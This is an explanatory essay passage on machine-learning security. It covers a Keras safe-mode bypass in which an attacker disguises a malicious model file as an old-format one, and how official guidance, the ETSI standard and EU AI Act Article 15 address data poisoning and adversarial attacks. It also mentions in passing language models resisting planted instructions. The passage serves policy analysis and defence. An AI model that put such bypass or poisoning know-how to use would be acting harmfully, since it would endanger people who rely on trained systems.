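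Lai and Spring's argument is strongest for files and permissions, where existing remedies would have worked without changing the learning algorithm. It is weakest for pictures and training records, because designers would have had to invent the remedies, which would have made their models less accurate for honest users.

Even simple fixes can be awkward to add later. Smith and Ingram describe a safe mode that the developers of Keras, a popular machine-learning library, added to stop model files from running hidden code. Keras still opens files from older versions without that protection so that people can keep using them, which lets an attacker bypass safe mode by presenting a malicious file as an old one. If Keras had included the protection from its first version, it would not have needed to make this exception for older files.

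### What official rules require

On 22 May 2025, American and allied security agencies published *AI Data Security* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2025), a guide to protecting the data that organisations use to train and run AI. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) summarises its three main risks as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift. Drift, a gradual change in the data a model receives, breaks the same-distribution assumption without any attacker. The agencies recommend controls for four phases of a system's life, but they can't compel most companies to adopt them. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says only that federal bodies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure "are encouraged" to review the guide.

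ETSI published the standard EN 304 223, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), in December 2025. ETSI describes it in *A world first* (2026) as the first global standard with minimum security requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain, across the whole life of a system. Buyers can put a standard's specific requirements in a contract, but companies don't have to follow the standard unless a contract or law requires it.

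| Document | Who has to follow it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint data security guidance, May 2025 | Voluntary for most organisations | Protecting data from collection to use |
| NIST's attack taxonomy, 2025 | Nobody; it is a reference work | Names and classes for attacks and defences |
| ETSI EN 304 223, December 2025 | Anyone whose contract or regulator requires it | Minimum security for AI models and systems |
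| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, after a postponement | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

Article 15 is the only legal duty in the table. It requires providers to make high-risk systems resistant to people who try to alter the systems' outputs or performance. Most credit-scoring models for individuals count as high-risk. The article names data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address "where appropriate". That wording seems sensible because no one can promise complete protection, but it leaves courts and regulators to decide how much is enough. The duty isn't yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

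These rules might not have applied to the designers of the early algorithms. According to a Slovene catalogue entry for the standard, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), it isn't meant for academics who build and test AI only for research and never deploy it. Much of the early work on learning algorithms was research of this kind. The duty would then have fallen on the companies that later turned the algorithms into spam filters, loan models and medical software. They would have known more about likely attackers than the researchers did, but would have had less freedom to change the algorithms.

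There is little evidence that any of these documents has changed what developers do. Their clearest influence so far is on other documents. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains that EN 304 223 builds on earlier guidelines from British and American agencies and on a British code of practice. Malicious Pickle files persisted into early 2025, which shows that knowing about a flaw wasn't enough to remove it. But that was before the joint guidance and the ETSI standard came out, so it can't show whether they work. Language models have become better at resisting planted instructions, but their developers had commercial reasons to improve them even without these documents.

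A fair test would compare practice before and after the guidance. Carlini and colleagues found cryptographic hashes in two of ten datasets, which could be a starting point because anyone can check whether newer datasets include them. If many more do, the guidance may be part of the reason, but so may their own warning, which came two years earlier.
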